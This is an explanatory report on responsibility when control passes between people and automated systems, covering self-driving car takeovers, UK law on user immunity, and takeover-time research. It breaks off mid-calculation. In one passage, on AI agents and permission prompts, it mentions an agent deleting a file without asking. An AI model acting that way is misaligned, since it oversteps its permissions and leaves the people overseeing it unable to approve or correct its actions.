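# Responsibility gaps when control passes between humans and automated systems

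## What happens when control passes between a person and a machine?

A handover is a transfer of control over a task between a person and a machine. Partly self-driving cars hand control to the person in the driver's seat, autopilots hand it to pilots, and AI systems that do office and software work hand decisions back to the people who started them. Handovers take time because someone who has been doing something else cannot act well immediately. If something goes wrong before she is ready, she may be the only person nominally in charge. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where a harm seems to call for someone to be responsible but nobody meets the conditions for responsibility. They disagree about whether such gaps exist.

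### A takeover on the motorway

A car is driving itself along a motorway at 70 miles an hour while the woman in the driving seat watches a film on the built-in screen. The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* provides for this by creating the role of "user-in-charge", a person who is in position to control the vehicle but is not controlling it. The UK Department for Transport explains in *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) that such a person need not watch the road but must stay awake and in the seat. Some way ahead, roadworks have removed the lane markings, and the car cannot drive itself without them.

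The next steps follow a fairly standard sequence. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviewed a hundred articles on takeovers and set out the steps in order. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which governs automated lane-keeping systems, specifies what the car must do at several of them.

The car's system detects that the car is about to leave the conditions it can handle. It issues a takeover request, a signal that a person must take control, using a light and either a sound or a vibration. The film cuts out. The car keeps driving and may slow down, but it generally may not stop unless something on the road forces it to. Within four seconds, the warning must become more insistent and include something the woman can feel.

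The driver looks up and has to build situation awareness, which means perceiving what is going on, understanding it, and anticipating what comes next. She sees cones and a lorry, works out that the lane is closing, and expects the lorry to pull across in front of her. Liang and colleagues describe a typical lag at this stage, because different things compete for her attention. Meanwhile, she moves her hands to the wheel and her feet to the pedals. In the studies reviewed, the time people took to get physically ready hardly changed from one scenario to another, perhaps because the movement is largely reflex. Having her hands on the wheel is therefore poor evidence that she has understood the road.

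The driver then makes her first deliberate input, which researchers usually define as turning the steering wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10 per cent of the way. She is now driving, though perhaps not well. She may still be correcting her steering and finding out where the other cars are, and she takes some time longer to gain stable control. To allow for this, the UN regulation lets the car keep helping with the steering after the system has switched off and gradually withdraw that help.

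Researchers measure the sequence with three quantities. The time budget runs from the takeover request to the moment the automation stops coping. The takeover time runs from the request to the person's first deliberate input (or, if there was no request, from the event that called for action). Liang and colleagues propose the term takeover buffer for what is left over:

takeover buffer = time budget − takeover time

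Say the request comes ten seconds before the car reaches the cones. If the woman steers after four seconds, the buffer is six seconds, or about 190 metres of road at 70 miles an hour. If she needs twelve seconds, the buffer is minus two seconds, and the car travels about 60 metres past the last point its system could handle before she steers.

If nobody takes over, a car that meets the UN regulation performs a minimal risk manoeuvre to reach a safe state. It turns on its hazard lights and stops, in its own lane if it can manage nothing better. It must wait at least ten seconds after asking the driver to take over before it begins the manoeuvre, unless it has suffered a severe failure.

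Liang and colleagues want the buffer to be positive but small, because people can mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. A positive buffer is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because takeover time is measured only up to the first input, and a frightened person with too little time can make that input very quickly and very badly. Takeover times also vary a great deal between people and situations.

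### Who must watch the road?

The woman may watch a film only if the car has taken on enough of the driving. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard that most of the industry uses, has six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). Levels 2, 3 and 4 matter most for handovers, and they differ mainly in who must watch the road.

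At Level 2 the person must watch the road. The car may be steering, braking and accelerating, but according to the levels chart in *SAE Update* (2022), the driver must supervise constantly and step in as needed. The driver therefore remains responsible under the United Nations' rules for driver control assistance systems. At Level 3 the system watches the road, and the person must be ready to take over on request. At Level 4 the system watches the road and can also bring the car to a safe state without human help. *Driving Automation Definitions*, Newly Possible's plain-language guide to the standard, offers the good rule of thumb that anyone expected to pay attention is still driving.

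These levels describe people's roles, which may differ from what they actually do. SAE International gives the example of a driver who stops monitoring the road while cruise control manages the speed. She still has the role of driver, even though she is neglecting it.

The border between Levels 3 and 4 is also less clear than the definitions suggest. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, whose joint 2022 report recommended the legislation that became the UK Act, pointed out that a "safe stop" can mean stopping in a live lane. They also noted that some Level 3 systems can make a safe stop in some conditions, and that a Level 4 system can break down too badly to make one properly. They abandoned the distinction and asked instead whether a vehicle is safe when no human is monitoring it.

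Someone watching a film is not monitoring anything but still has to respond to a request to take over. The Law Commissions called this being receptive, and borrowed SAE's example of a person who hears a fire alarm without having been watching it. The distinction between monitoring and being receptive works well for explaining how people notice an alarm. It is less useful for explaining what happens next, because someone who hears an alarm still has to find out where the fire is.

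### Handovers with and without warning

The roadworks produced an unplanned handover, which the United Nations define as one whose cause was unknown in advance, such as bad weather, an approaching ambulance or a load falling off a lorry. The car must request the handover as soon as it detects the problem, so the time available depends on the problem. A planned handover has a cause the system knew about beforehand, typically the motorway exit, so the regulation requires the car to make the request early enough that it can still stop before the exit if the woman ignores it.

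In both cases the machine starts the handover. A person can also start one by switching the system off or by taking hold of the wheel and steering, braking or accelerating. To prevent accidental handovers, the UN regulation requires something like a double press to switch the system off, and the car must make sure that the driver is in control of the steering. The driver can also prompt the car to start a handover. If she unbuckles her belt or leaves the seat for more than a second, the car must issue a takeover request, even if nothing about the road has changed. If the system has detected an imminent collision, it may weaken or suppress her inputs, which briefly prevents her from taking over.

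Control passes in the other direction, from driver to car, when she switches the system on. The regulation treats this as the easier case. The system can only turn on if she is belted in and available to take over, the road is of the right type, and the system has passed its own checks.

All of these handovers come with some signal. In a silent failure, the automation can no longer handle the situation but issues no takeover request. Suppose the system misreads the cones and drives on. Without a request there is no time budget, and the woman can respond only if she notices the problem herself. A Level 2 driver who is supervising the system as required might notice it, but someone absorbed in a film almost certainly will not.

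Some rules expect the user of an automated car to notice certain problems without being alerted. SAE's standard assumes that a Level 3 user will notice and deal with a burst tyre, and German law requires the driver to take over when "obvious circumstances" show that the system can no longer be used. The Law Commissions had "grave reservations" about such exceptions. They suspected that the exceptions were based on what the system cannot do, when they should be based on what an inattentive person can do, and they worried that users would end up taking the blame for the automation's failures. They recommended that a car should not count as self-driving if its safety depends on the user reacting to anything on the road without a request. That seems right, because a rule that allows people to look away should not rely on them to notice hazards.

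### The ironies of automation

So far the woman's problem has been too little time. An older and in some ways deeper worry is that automation changes the person who has to step in. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, is the classic statement of this worry. It dealt mainly with industrial plants and drew some examples from the flight deck. Designers automate a process partly because they think the human operator is unreliable, but they then leave that operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate, which tend to include emergencies.

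An operator who takes over from a machine in an emergency is out of practice. Physical skills fade with disuse, especially timing and judging how hard to push, so an expert who has spent years watching a machine may perform like a beginner. She may overshoot and then overcorrect, and she will find it hard to tell whether the readings show a fault in the plant or her own clumsiness. Yet the machine has usually handed over control because something is wrong, so the job then requires more skill than average.

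The operator who takes over is also badly informed. Bainbridge observed that operators who ran a plant by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over in a hurry has no such time and must act on the little she can see. Constant monitoring does not solve this, because laboratory studies had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Good automation can make matters worse by compensating for a developing fault until it is beyond control, so Bainbridge advised that "automatic systems should fail obviously". The paper's last irony is that the most reliable systems, which hardly ever need a human, may need the most spent on training operators, because they get no practice on the job.

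This argument builds on earlier studies, and not all of it applies to cars. Drivers do not need a quarter of an hour to get the feel of a motorway. A car can also usually stop, whereas operators must stabilise an aircraft in the air because they cannot shut it down, to use Bainbridge's example. But the central point still applies. As the automation improves, the person who must step in when it fails becomes less practised and less informed.

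Bainbridge's irony may apply to office work as well. An AI agent is a language-model system that uses software tools to carry out many steps towards a goal, with limited human direction. An agent asked to fix a fault in a company's billing software, for example, might read the code, change it, run the tests and try again if they fail. Agents often stop at a permission prompt, a pause to ask a person to approve an action before the agent takes it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the irony holds for the people who answer these prompts. To approve a step sensibly, a person has to know the agent's plan, past actions and current state. But agents produce this information faster than anyone can review it, and long reliance on them weakens the skills needed to review it.

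This position paper describes the evidence on agents as "emerging". The comparison with the car is also limited, because a permission prompt normally waits for an answer, so the person lacks knowledge more than time. But an agent that deletes a file without asking has failed silently, just as the car did when it misread the cones.

### Control, knowledge and kinds of responsibility

Before holding someone responsible for a harm, philosophers have traditionally asked whether she had control over what happened and whether she knew what she was doing. *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024), a survey of the debate, lists both among the ordinary conditions of responsibility, along with an opportunity to act otherwise. In a takeover, that opportunity is much the same thing as control.

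The knowledge and control conditions can fail separately or together during a handover. One second after the request, the woman may have seen the lorry and understood what it is about to do, but she has no control while her hands are still in her lap. Or she may seize the wheel and swerve before she has noticed the car beside her, which gives her control of at least the steering without the knowledge. In a silent failure she has neither, because she does not know that there is anything to control.

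Her lack of control at the critical moment does not automatically excuse her. If she had climbed into the back to sleep, she would also have had no control then, but she would have given it up earlier, when she knew what she was doing and could have done otherwise. Other people may still be responsible too, including the engineers, who had months to think about how long the warning should be.

The answer also depends on which kind of responsibility is in question. Suppose the car hits a road worker. Moral blame concerns whether anyone deserves to be resented or condemned, and some philosophers would add whether anyone owes the worker an explanation or an apology. Criminal liability concerns whether the state may punish someone, and civil liability concerns who must pay. One kind can exist without the others. Under the Law Commissions' recommended scheme, the user cannot be prosecuted for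 the way the car drove itself, the regulator takes up the bad driving with the company that answers for the vehicle, and an insurer compensates the victim without proof of fault. The worker could therefore be paid in full although no one was to blame. Da Silva ties responsibility gaps to the moral kind, so on that view the insurer's payment would not close a gap, and the user's immunity from prosecution would not by itself create one.

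Unlike all of these, the duties of a role apply before anything has gone wrong. As the Department for Transport describes the role, the woman watching the film must hold a licence, be sober, stay awake and be able to take over driving within the time allowed. Whether she has kept those duties does not depend on whether the journey ends safely.

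## Who is responsible under UK law when a self-driving car asks its user to take over?

Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for the way the car drives until the time allowed for a takeover runs out. After that, she is usually legally responsible as a driver again, even if she has not touched the wheel. The relevant sections apply in England, Wales and Scotland. They have had no practical effect so far because the government cannot authorise any car as self-driving until a statement of safety principles has taken effect, and the statement was still a draft in late November 2026. No court has interpreted the sections, so some of the harder cases are open to argument.

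### What counts as self-driving

Under section 1 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car passes the "self-driving test" if its makers intend one of its features to drive it autonomously and that feature can do so safely and legally. The car travels autonomously only if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the car or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention" in the driving. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024) explain that a car fails the test if it needs someone to watch the road, ready to step in.

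A car drives "safely" and "legally" if it drives to an acceptably safe standard and with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. The same car might pass this test on a motorway in daylight and fail it in a town at night, so the government authorises it only for the places and conditions in which it passes. Some features, such as one that drives an airport shuttle, do not need anyone on board who can drive, and a licensed operator oversees the journey. A feature that can manage only the motorway part of a journey needs a user-in-charge who can take over the driving.

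The two Law Commissions explain why the line is drawn here in their joint report, *Automated Vehicles* (2022). It would be unfair to blame people for missing what the law had let them ignore, so everyone needs to know exactly when that permission applies. Many of the people and organisations they consulted also feared cars that are called self-driving but still need someone to supervise them. Such a car may fail often enough to be dangerous but too rarely to keep its supervisor alert. There was also a commercial argument that companies have a reason to build cars that are safe without their customers' attention if that is the only way to offer customers the freedom to do something else.

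### What the car must do when it needs a driver

UK law calls the takeover request a "transition demand" and the time it allows the "transition period". Section 7 of the Act does not tell manufacturers how to design either. It obliges the Secretary of State for Transport to write requirements that achieve five things, as far as is reasonably practicable:

- Anyone who might legally be the user can perceive the demand, including users with disabilities.
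- The period is long enough for the user to prepare to take control and then take it.
- The car goes on driving itself safely and legally during the period.
- The car alerts the user again when the period ends.
- The car deals safely with the situation if the user has not taken over by then.

The requirement about disabilities affects many people. About one person in six has some hearing loss, which does not stop anyone from driving an ordinary car. The Law Commissions recommended a vibration or similar signal as well as lights and sounds, partly because they thought it would be perverse if fewer people could use self-driving cars than the cars they replaced.

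Section 7 does not specify how many seconds a user must be given to take over. The commissions had declined to suggest a number, because the time a person needs depends on the road, the light and how absorbed they are in what they are doing. Some of the people they consulted doubted that anyone could safely take over a moving car without far more than ten seconds' notice, while others wanted shorter periods in emergencies, for example when a pedestrian was in danger. The commissions expected each company to justify its own period in a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, and to disclose how often users were likely to miss the demand.

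### The immunity and its limits

The woman watching a film is a user-in-charge only while an authorised feature is driving the car. Under section 47 of the Act, she then commits no offence that arises from the way the car is driven. This immunity covers offences ranging from dangerous driving to speeding and the misuse of lights and indicators. Many of these offences are "strict liability", meaning that a court can convict without proof of fault. Without the immunity, a court could convict her of speeding because the car exceeded the limit while she was lawfully watching the film.

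Section 49 treats her as the driver for every other purpose. According to the department's notes, she must see that the car is insured and roadworthy, that its load is secure and that any children are wearing seat belts. The immunity also does not cover her own condition or qualifications. If she climbs into the back to sleep, she stops being a user-in-charge and loses the immunity for what the car does next, but she keeps a driver's duties until someone else takes her place or the feature is switched off. She may also commit a new offence of using a vehicle with nobody in position to control it, which has an aggravated form if someone is killed or seriously injured.

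Section 48 lists the exceptions to the immunity, and three of them are fairly narrow. The user is responsible for where the car is standing if she chooses to get out and leave it there, and for unpaid tolls. She also loses the immunity if she tampers with the car so that it drives itself somewhere it is not authorised to, or if she knows that someone else has tampered with it in this way. If the government withdraws the authorisation and she could not reasonably be expected to know, she keeps the immunity.

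Under the remaining exception, which is the important one for handovers, the immunity does not cover anything that happens after the car has issued a proper transition demand and the transition period has ended.

### Three crashes in twelve seconds

Suppose the film-watcher's car is doing 70 miles an hour, or 31.3 metres a second, when it issues a transition demand because of the roadworks ahead. If the transition period is ten seconds and the car keeps its speed, it covers about 313 metres before the period ends. The ten seconds is only an illustration, since the government has not set a figure.

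**The car hits a road worker at second six.** It has travelled 188 metres, and the woman is still working out what the cones mean. A human who drove like this might face a charge of careless or dangerous driving. She is immune because she is still the user-in-charge and the period has not ended, regardless of how quickly she was responding or whether she was responding at all. The car was supposed to keep driving safely until the period ended, so the company behind it will have to explain why it hit the worker.

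**She takes the wheel at second eight and hits the worker at second nine.** She stopped being the user-in-charge when she took control, 31 metres before the collision. Section 47(3) still protects her only if the offence results from something the car did while she was its user-in-charge, such as steering towards the closed lane. The offence must also not result from her own driving falling below what could reasonably be expected of a careful and competent driver in the circumstances. She is therefore immune if the car left her one second from a collision that no such driver could have avoided, but not if she had a clear road and swerved the wrong way.

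Much depends on the words "in the circumstances". It is fairer to compare the woman with a careful and competent driver who has just looked up from a film than with one who has been watching the road for an hour. The second driver would have seen the worker much earlier, but the law did not require the woman to watch. A court would probably take this view, although the Act does not settle the point.

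**Nobody takes over, and the car hits the worker twelve seconds after issuing the demand.** The car has travelled 376 metres in that time, 63 of them after the period for taking over ended. Section 48(1) removes the woman's immunity. The Law Commissions wanted two safeguards against a missed takeover. The user should become responsible for the driving when the period ends, whether or not she has taken control, and the car should reduce the danger by itself, at least by making a controlled stop in its lane.

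If the car fails at this, the woman may get her immunity back, because section 48(2) restores it where the offence results from the car breaching the requirements about missed takeovers. A car that continues at full speed into a group of workers has almost certainly breached them, so she would probably be immune.

A stop can have a bad outcome without being a breach, however. The commissions accepted that on rare occasions a car's stop might be illegal or increase the risk to other people, and that regulators might still find this acceptable. If the car does what its authorisation requires and stops in a live lane, and a van runs into the back of it, there is no breach, so section 48(2) does not help the woman.

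Prosecutors must still prove an offence after the user loses her immunity, and a provision in section 49 could make this difficult. It treats her as a driver who did what she actually did, but not as having caused any particular behaviour of the car that she did not cause. According to the department's notes, she is responsible for the outcome of not taking back control once the period ends. The two are consistent if her offence is failing to drive when she should have, but harder to reconcile if she is charged over a specific manoeuvre that the car made. The courts will probably have to resolve this.

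### Who has to prove what

In a criminal trial the prosecution normally proves everything. Section 51 of the Act moves part of that work to the user.

| Collision | What the user must do | What the prosecution must do |
|---|---|---|
| Second six, car driving | Prove that she was the user-in-charge and that the period had not ended | Nothing can save the charge if she succeeds |
| Second nine, user driving | Prove that she was the user-in-charge when the car did what led to the crash, and that the period had not ended | Probably prove that her own driving was below standard and contributed |
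| Second twelve, nobody driving | Produce enough evidence to suggest that the car breached its requirements for a missed takeover | Prove beyond reasonable doubt that it did not |

A defendant who has to prove something normally has to show only that it is more likely than not. The second row includes the word "probably" because the Act does not state who must address the quality of the user's driving. Section 51 does not list it among the things the defendant must prove, which suggests that the prosecution must address it.

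For the crash at second twelve, she only has to raise a real doubt, and the prosecution then has to remove it. This generous rule is right because she is in no position to prove what the car's software did or whether it met a technical requirement.

The woman's burden of proof at second six is heavier than it looks, because she depends on the car's records to show whether she or the car was driving and whether nine seconds had passed or eleven. A ministerial statement to the UK Parliament about the new framework noted that insurers will need timestamped data from the car, showing whether the system was active, to determine who is liable. A defendant needs that data at least as much as an insurer does. If the records are missing or wrong, under the Act she must still prove what they would have shown.

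### The cost of being slow and the cost of being early

The rules work well when a user chooses to ignore a demand to take over, but less well when she responds at once and is too slow. Suppose she needs thirteen seconds and the car lawfully gives her ten, so her takeover buffer is negative. The demand was valid and the car has met its legal requirements, so she loses her immunity when the ten seconds end, even though she has been trying to take over since the demand began. Section 48 makes no exception for effort. Her protection then has to come from the definition of the offence, which gives her some protection if prosecutors must prove careless driving but very little if the offence is one of strict liability.

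The threat of prosecution, the Law Commissions' first line of defence, is therefore weaker than it appears. It may get an idle user to respond, but it cannot make someone who is already responding understand the road any faster. Slow users depend instead on the duty in section 7 to make the transition period long enough. That duty is to set requirements for cars in general, so it does not guarantee that the period will be long enough for every user.

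The immunity also treats an early takeover oddly. If the woman leaves the wheel alone until second nine, she is immune whatever the car hits, but if she takes it at second eight to try to help, her protection depends on how well she drives. A well-informed, cynical user might therefore wait until the last moment. Probably few people would make this calculation with a lorry pulling across in front of them, but carmakers and driving instructors will have to decide what to advise, and the stance that best protects a user legally may not be the safest on the road.

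### When the car issues no demand

All three crashes followed a transition demand. In a silent failure the car issues no demand, so no transition period starts and section 48(1) cannot apply. If the car misreads the cones and drives into the closed lane without asking the woman to take over, she is immune however long she goes on watching the film.

In Germany, by contrast, section 1b of the Road Traffic Act, the source of the "obvious circumstances" rule, allows the driver to turn away from the road but requires her to remain *wahrnehmungsbereit*, or ready to perceive. The Law Commissions reported that members of Germany's upper house, when considering the rule, suggested important road signs and bad weather as examples of obvious circumstances. A German court could therefore have to decide whether a row of cones was obvious to a driver who was watching a film.

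The commissions doubted that a distracted person would notice a road sign or realise that the car had disobeyed it. French law raised a similar difficulty because it required users to make way for emergency vehicles and seemed to assume that they would hear the siren. A user who was deaf or playing loud music might not hear it.

The British rule also has a drawback. If the woman looks up, sees the car heading for the worker and has plenty of time to brake but does nothing, the German duty plainly covers her. On a straightforward reading of section 47, the British immunity protects her, because the offence still arises from the way the car was driven and she is still its user-in-charge. Most people would think she had done something very wrong. The commissions' solution accepts occasional cases like this to avoid any argument about what an inattentive person should have noticed. That is a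 reasonable trade-off, since inattentive users will surely far outnumber callous ones.

### Who answers when the user is immune

Every authorised car must have an authorised self-driving entity, a company (or in principle an individual) that takes responsibility for how the car drives. It may be the manufacturer, the software developer or a joint venture between them, and its name goes on a public register. It must be competent, of good repute and financially sound. According to *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, being financially sound means having enough money to keep the software updated throughout the car's life and to pay any penalties.

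The Act lets the regulator sanction the company even when no human has committed an offence. A car commits a "traffic infraction" if it does anything that would be an offence, or would attract a penalty charge, if a person did it. So when the car hits the worker at second six, its careless driving still counts as an infraction, even though the woman is immune. The regulator can fine the company, order it to comply with its obligations or order it to provide redress. The Secretary of State can also restrict, suspend or withdraw the car's authorisation, with or without the company's agreement. All of these sanctions are civil.

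For compensation, the worker has a no-fault claim against the insurer under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 if the car caused the accident while driving itself. If the woman was driving at second nine, he may instead have an ordinary claim against her, which her compulsory motor insurance should cover. The timing of the handover therefore matters more to the insurers and the woman than to him, as long as the car was insured.

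Separate inspectors may investigate what happened. Like air accident investigators, they work to prevent future crashes and may not assign blame. For example, an inspector could report that a driver braked only five metres before the collision, but not that she was at fault.

### A death with nobody to convict

Suppose the worker hit at second six dies. The woman is immune. The company has maintained its software properly and told the regulator the truth, but the car handled an arrangement of cones badly. The insurer pays the worker's family and the regulator suspends the authorisation, but quite possibly no court can convict anyone.

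A person may still commit an offence by tampering with the car, interfering with the road, or using a self-driving car in a dangerous state. According to the Act's notes, the Law Commissions found that existing offences, including corporate manslaughter, left gaps in companies' criminal liability. Parliament therefore created new offences for companies that mislead the regulator or withhold information relevant to safety. These offences punish dishonesty, so a company that is honest but mistaken does not commit them.

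There is a good case for accepting this. Convicting the woman would punish her for doing what the law allowed. Convicting an engineer would usually mean singling out one of many people whose decisions contributed. A conviction also does little about the danger, since a ban takes only one careless driver off the road, whereas suspending an authorisation can stop every car with the same fault. The Law Commissions wanted the regulator and the company to focus on understanding what had happened and learning from it. This should be easier if engineers can describe a mistake without confessing to a crime, provided that hiding the mistake is a crime.

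However, a fine may not feel like justice to the worker's family, and a large company might treat it as a running cost. The commissions expected the regulator and the company to resolve the matter between them, which leaves the family out of the process. *Automated vehicles* (Department for Transport, 2026) summarises responses to the government's 2025 questions about safety principles. Some respondents were uneasy about accountability and thought the plans relied too heavily on safety cases written by manufacturers, with too little independent scrutiny.

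On balance, the commissions had the better argument about the crash at second six. The worker's family would be compensated, and a named company would have to answer to a regulator with serious powers. The only thing missing would be a defendant who deserved to be convicted. But the argument depends on the regulator using its powers, and it has no record yet. The crash at second twelve is more troubling because the user could be prosecuted even though she may have been trying to take over and needed three more seconds.

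### What the government has still to decide

The length of the transition period determines when criminal responsibility can return to the user, and the government has not set that length. In December 2025 it asked, in a call for evidence titled *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, whether there should be a stated minimum and, if so, what it should be.

The obvious candidate for the takeover period is ten seconds, the minimum in UN Regulation 157. The call for evidence describes this as the de facto international benchmark, and the Law Commissions treated it as the minimum for lane-keeping systems. They also cited a research review published by the Department for Transport in 2021, which found no single accepted takeover time, although some earlier reviews had judged ten seconds adequate. Experiments with drivers are needed to determine whether it is enough.

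A newer UN regulation on automated driving systems in general may not set a minimum period either. The draft described in the call for evidence sets none and leaves each manufacturer to justify its own. In June 2026 the department expected the regulation to come into force in early 2027 if adopted.

A fixed minimum period for taking over is easy for users to learn and for courts to apply, but a period that suits a quiet motorway may be far too short for a crowded one. Leaving the period to the manufacturer allows for such differences. However, it also lets the company propose when its customer becomes liable to prosecution, and the company has a reason to prefer a short period because the car must drive safely throughout. A sensible compromise would be a legal minimum that manufacturers had to exceed wherever evidence showed that users needed longer.

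The call for evidence also included questions about whether the demand should vary with the situation or the user, and whether different makes of car should present it in the same way. Varying it by user could improve safety, since slower people could have longer to take over. But two people in identical cars would then become criminally responsible at different moments, and each would need to know when her own responsibility began.

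While the car drives itself, the user may watch the built-in screen, but using a mobile phone remains illegal. The government also asked whether to relax any of the existing bans. The Law Commissions had advised caution about allowing phone use or sleeping until more was known about how users respond to demands to take over. The permitted activities and the time allowed for taking over have to be decided together, because people take longer to leave an absorbing activity than a dull one. The commissions wanted the Highway Code to list acceptable activities and the government to publicise the list, citing a 2019 poll in which a third of motorists said they had not looked at the Code since passing their test.

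The government also asked whether users need special training, what it should teach and how often they should repeat it. An ordinary driving licence is currently enough, and the driving test does not include taking over a moving car from an automated system.

The call closed on 5 March 2026, and the department's page for it showed no government response when last checked in June. TransportXtra reported in *Self driving technology framework consultation launched* that a further consultation on the drafted framework would follow in the second half of 2026.

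The government consulted on the safety principles it will use to decide whether a car passes the self-driving test. The draft in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) has ten principles and sets the standard at that of a careful and competent human driver, which the department considers higher than that of the average driver. One principle is that a car should recognise its own limits and have a strategy for situations in which it might exceed them. The principles do not cover the safety of handing control back to a user, which the department has left to the rest of the framework. A car could therefore meet all ten without anyone having shown that its user can take over in time, so the rules for transition demands will have to address this.

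The government's press release, *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026), gave 9 September as that consultation's closing date. MPs debated driverless vehicles on 25 November 2026, and two days later Salisbury (2026), in *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules*, still described the principles as a draft. Parliament must approve them before they can take effect. In December 2025 the transport minister Simon Lightwood told Parliament that the Act was on track for full implementation in the second half of 2027 (*Driverless Vehicles*, Parallel Parliament, 2025), and the department repeated that date in June 2026.

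## How long do drivers need to take back control, and how well do they then drive?

In experiments, drivers take about three seconds on average to make their first deliberate input after a takeover request. A few take more than ten seconds, and some never respond. Drivers need longer to steady their driving, from about five to 40 seconds depending on the experiment. Most of these drivers were alert volunteers in simulators who knew they were taking part in an experiment, so it is uncertain how well the results apply to the public.

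### What 129 experiments found

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 experiments published between 2000 and 2018, with 4,556 participants. Only five of the experiments used a real car. In a typical experiment, a volunteer sat in a driving simulator and read, played a game or did some other task while the automation drove. An alarm then sounded, and the researchers timed the volunteer's first steering or braking movement.

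Zhang and colleagues collected 520 average takeover times from experiments, most of which tested several conditions. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. People took 0.87 seconds to brake for a bright red stop sign, and nearly 20 seconds to take over when they had a 60-second countdown. The mean therefore depends heavily on which experiments researchers have chosen to run. More than half of the conditions were urgent, meaning that a crash was at most eight seconds away or that the researchers had told people to respond as fast as they could.

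Comparisons within a single experiment are more informative, because the simulator and the instructions stay the same while one thing changes. These are the average differences that Zhang and colleagues found:

| What changed | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| A longer time budget instead of a shorter one | +1.35 seconds |
| Holding a device in the hand | +1.33 seconds |
| Having the eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 seconds |
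| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 seconds |
| Reading or watching something hands-free | +0.29 seconds |
| Being able to anticipate the request | −0.54 seconds |
| Getting a request instead of none | −0.58 seconds |
| Taking over for the second time | −1.00 seconds |
| A sound or vibration instead of a light alone | −1.41 seconds |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation and the type of signal are each based on five or fewer experiments, so they are less reliable than the others.

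By these measures, watching a film on the built-in screen delays the woman's response by about a third of a second, while holding a phone would delay it by more than a second. The difference may be largely due to the time needed to move her hands to the controls. Zhang and colleagues cite their own finding that moving the arms from a task to the controls takes longer than noticing and understanding the signal. In a later meta-analysis of 42 papers, *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers' takeover time* (2024), tasks that occupied the eyes and mind slowed people down, and tasks that also occupied the hands slowed them down more. These findings give some support to the British rule that lets the user watch the car's own screen but not pick up her phone.

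The pooled results of six experiments showed no clear effect of age, even though some compared groups with average ages of about 20 and 70. The results varied between experiments, however. Liang and colleagues compared two of them. In one, older people who had been reading took 4.33 seconds to take back control, compared with 3.61 seconds for younger people, while in the other, age had no significant effect.

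### Why people take longer when they have longer

Drivers with a longer time budget reliably take longer to respond, although a more distant hazard doesn't slow their reflexes. An earlier review by the engineers Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, which Zhang and colleagues summarise, found that people with three seconds to spare took 1.14 seconds on average and people with seven took 3.04.

Zhang and colleagues explain this with a distinction from research on ordinary braking, between how fast a driver can respond and how fast she is motivated to. If the car will hit something in three seconds, she grabs the wheel. If she has fifteen, she can first check the mirrors, put down her book and move her seat. Takeover time therefore reflects both her ability and how urgent she thinks the situation is. This may also explain why age has only a weak effect, since an older driver with slower reflexes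 may be more cautious and see less reason to wait.

In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton had 26 drivers either read a newspaper or monitor the system, then take control when the car prompted them. Nothing was urgent, and the drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). The slowest driver could perhaps have taken over in five seconds in an emergency, but the measurement does not show whether that driver was unable to go faster or saw no need to.

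Both kinds of experiment are therefore hard to use for setting a minimum period. The short times from emergencies show how fast frightened people can move, but people need longer to take over well. The long times from relaxed handovers include some unnecessary delay.

Drivers who get more time to take over respond more slowly, but the delay appears to be smaller than the time added. A review by McDonald and colleagues estimated that each additional second of time budget lengthens takeover time by 0.27 seconds. On that estimate, raising the budget from seven seconds to ten would make drivers about 0.8 seconds slower to respond but leave them about 2.2 more seconds to spare. The effect may also level off at longer budgets. Liang and colleagues list a 2024 experiment in which average takeover times were 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 seconds for budgets of 3, 7, 11 and 15 seconds, respectively.

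### The slow drivers behind the average

A time budget that suits the average driver will be too short for many others. Takeover times are right-skewed, with most drivers clustered at the quick end and a long tail who take much longer, because response times have a minimum of about half a second but no maximum. In the experiments that reported both the mean and the median, the slowest drivers raised the mean to about 12 per cent above the median.

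Conditions that lengthen the average takeover time also tend to make times vary more between drivers. Across 397 conditions, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between the mean takeover time and its standard deviation. If holding a phone adds a second to the average, the slowest drivers are therefore probably delayed by a good deal more than a second.

A worked example shows how much the tail matters. A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of a quantity follows the familiar bell curve, is a natural choice because it cannot fall below zero and has a long upper tail. Suppose that people holding a device have a mean takeover time (m) of 3.61 seconds, which is the average across the 108 handheld conditions in the pooled data. Suppose also that the standard deviation between drivers (s) is 2 seconds. That second number is an assumption, because the published spread for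 those conditions describes differences between averages and not between people. The bell curve for the logarithm then has variance σ² and mean μ:

σ² = ln(1 + s²/m²) = ln(1 + 4/13.03) ≈ 0.268, so σ ≈ 0.517

μ = ln m − σ²/2 ≈ 1.284 − 0.134 = 1.150

The share of drivers who need more than t seconds is

P(T > t) = 1 − Φ((ln t − μ)/σ)

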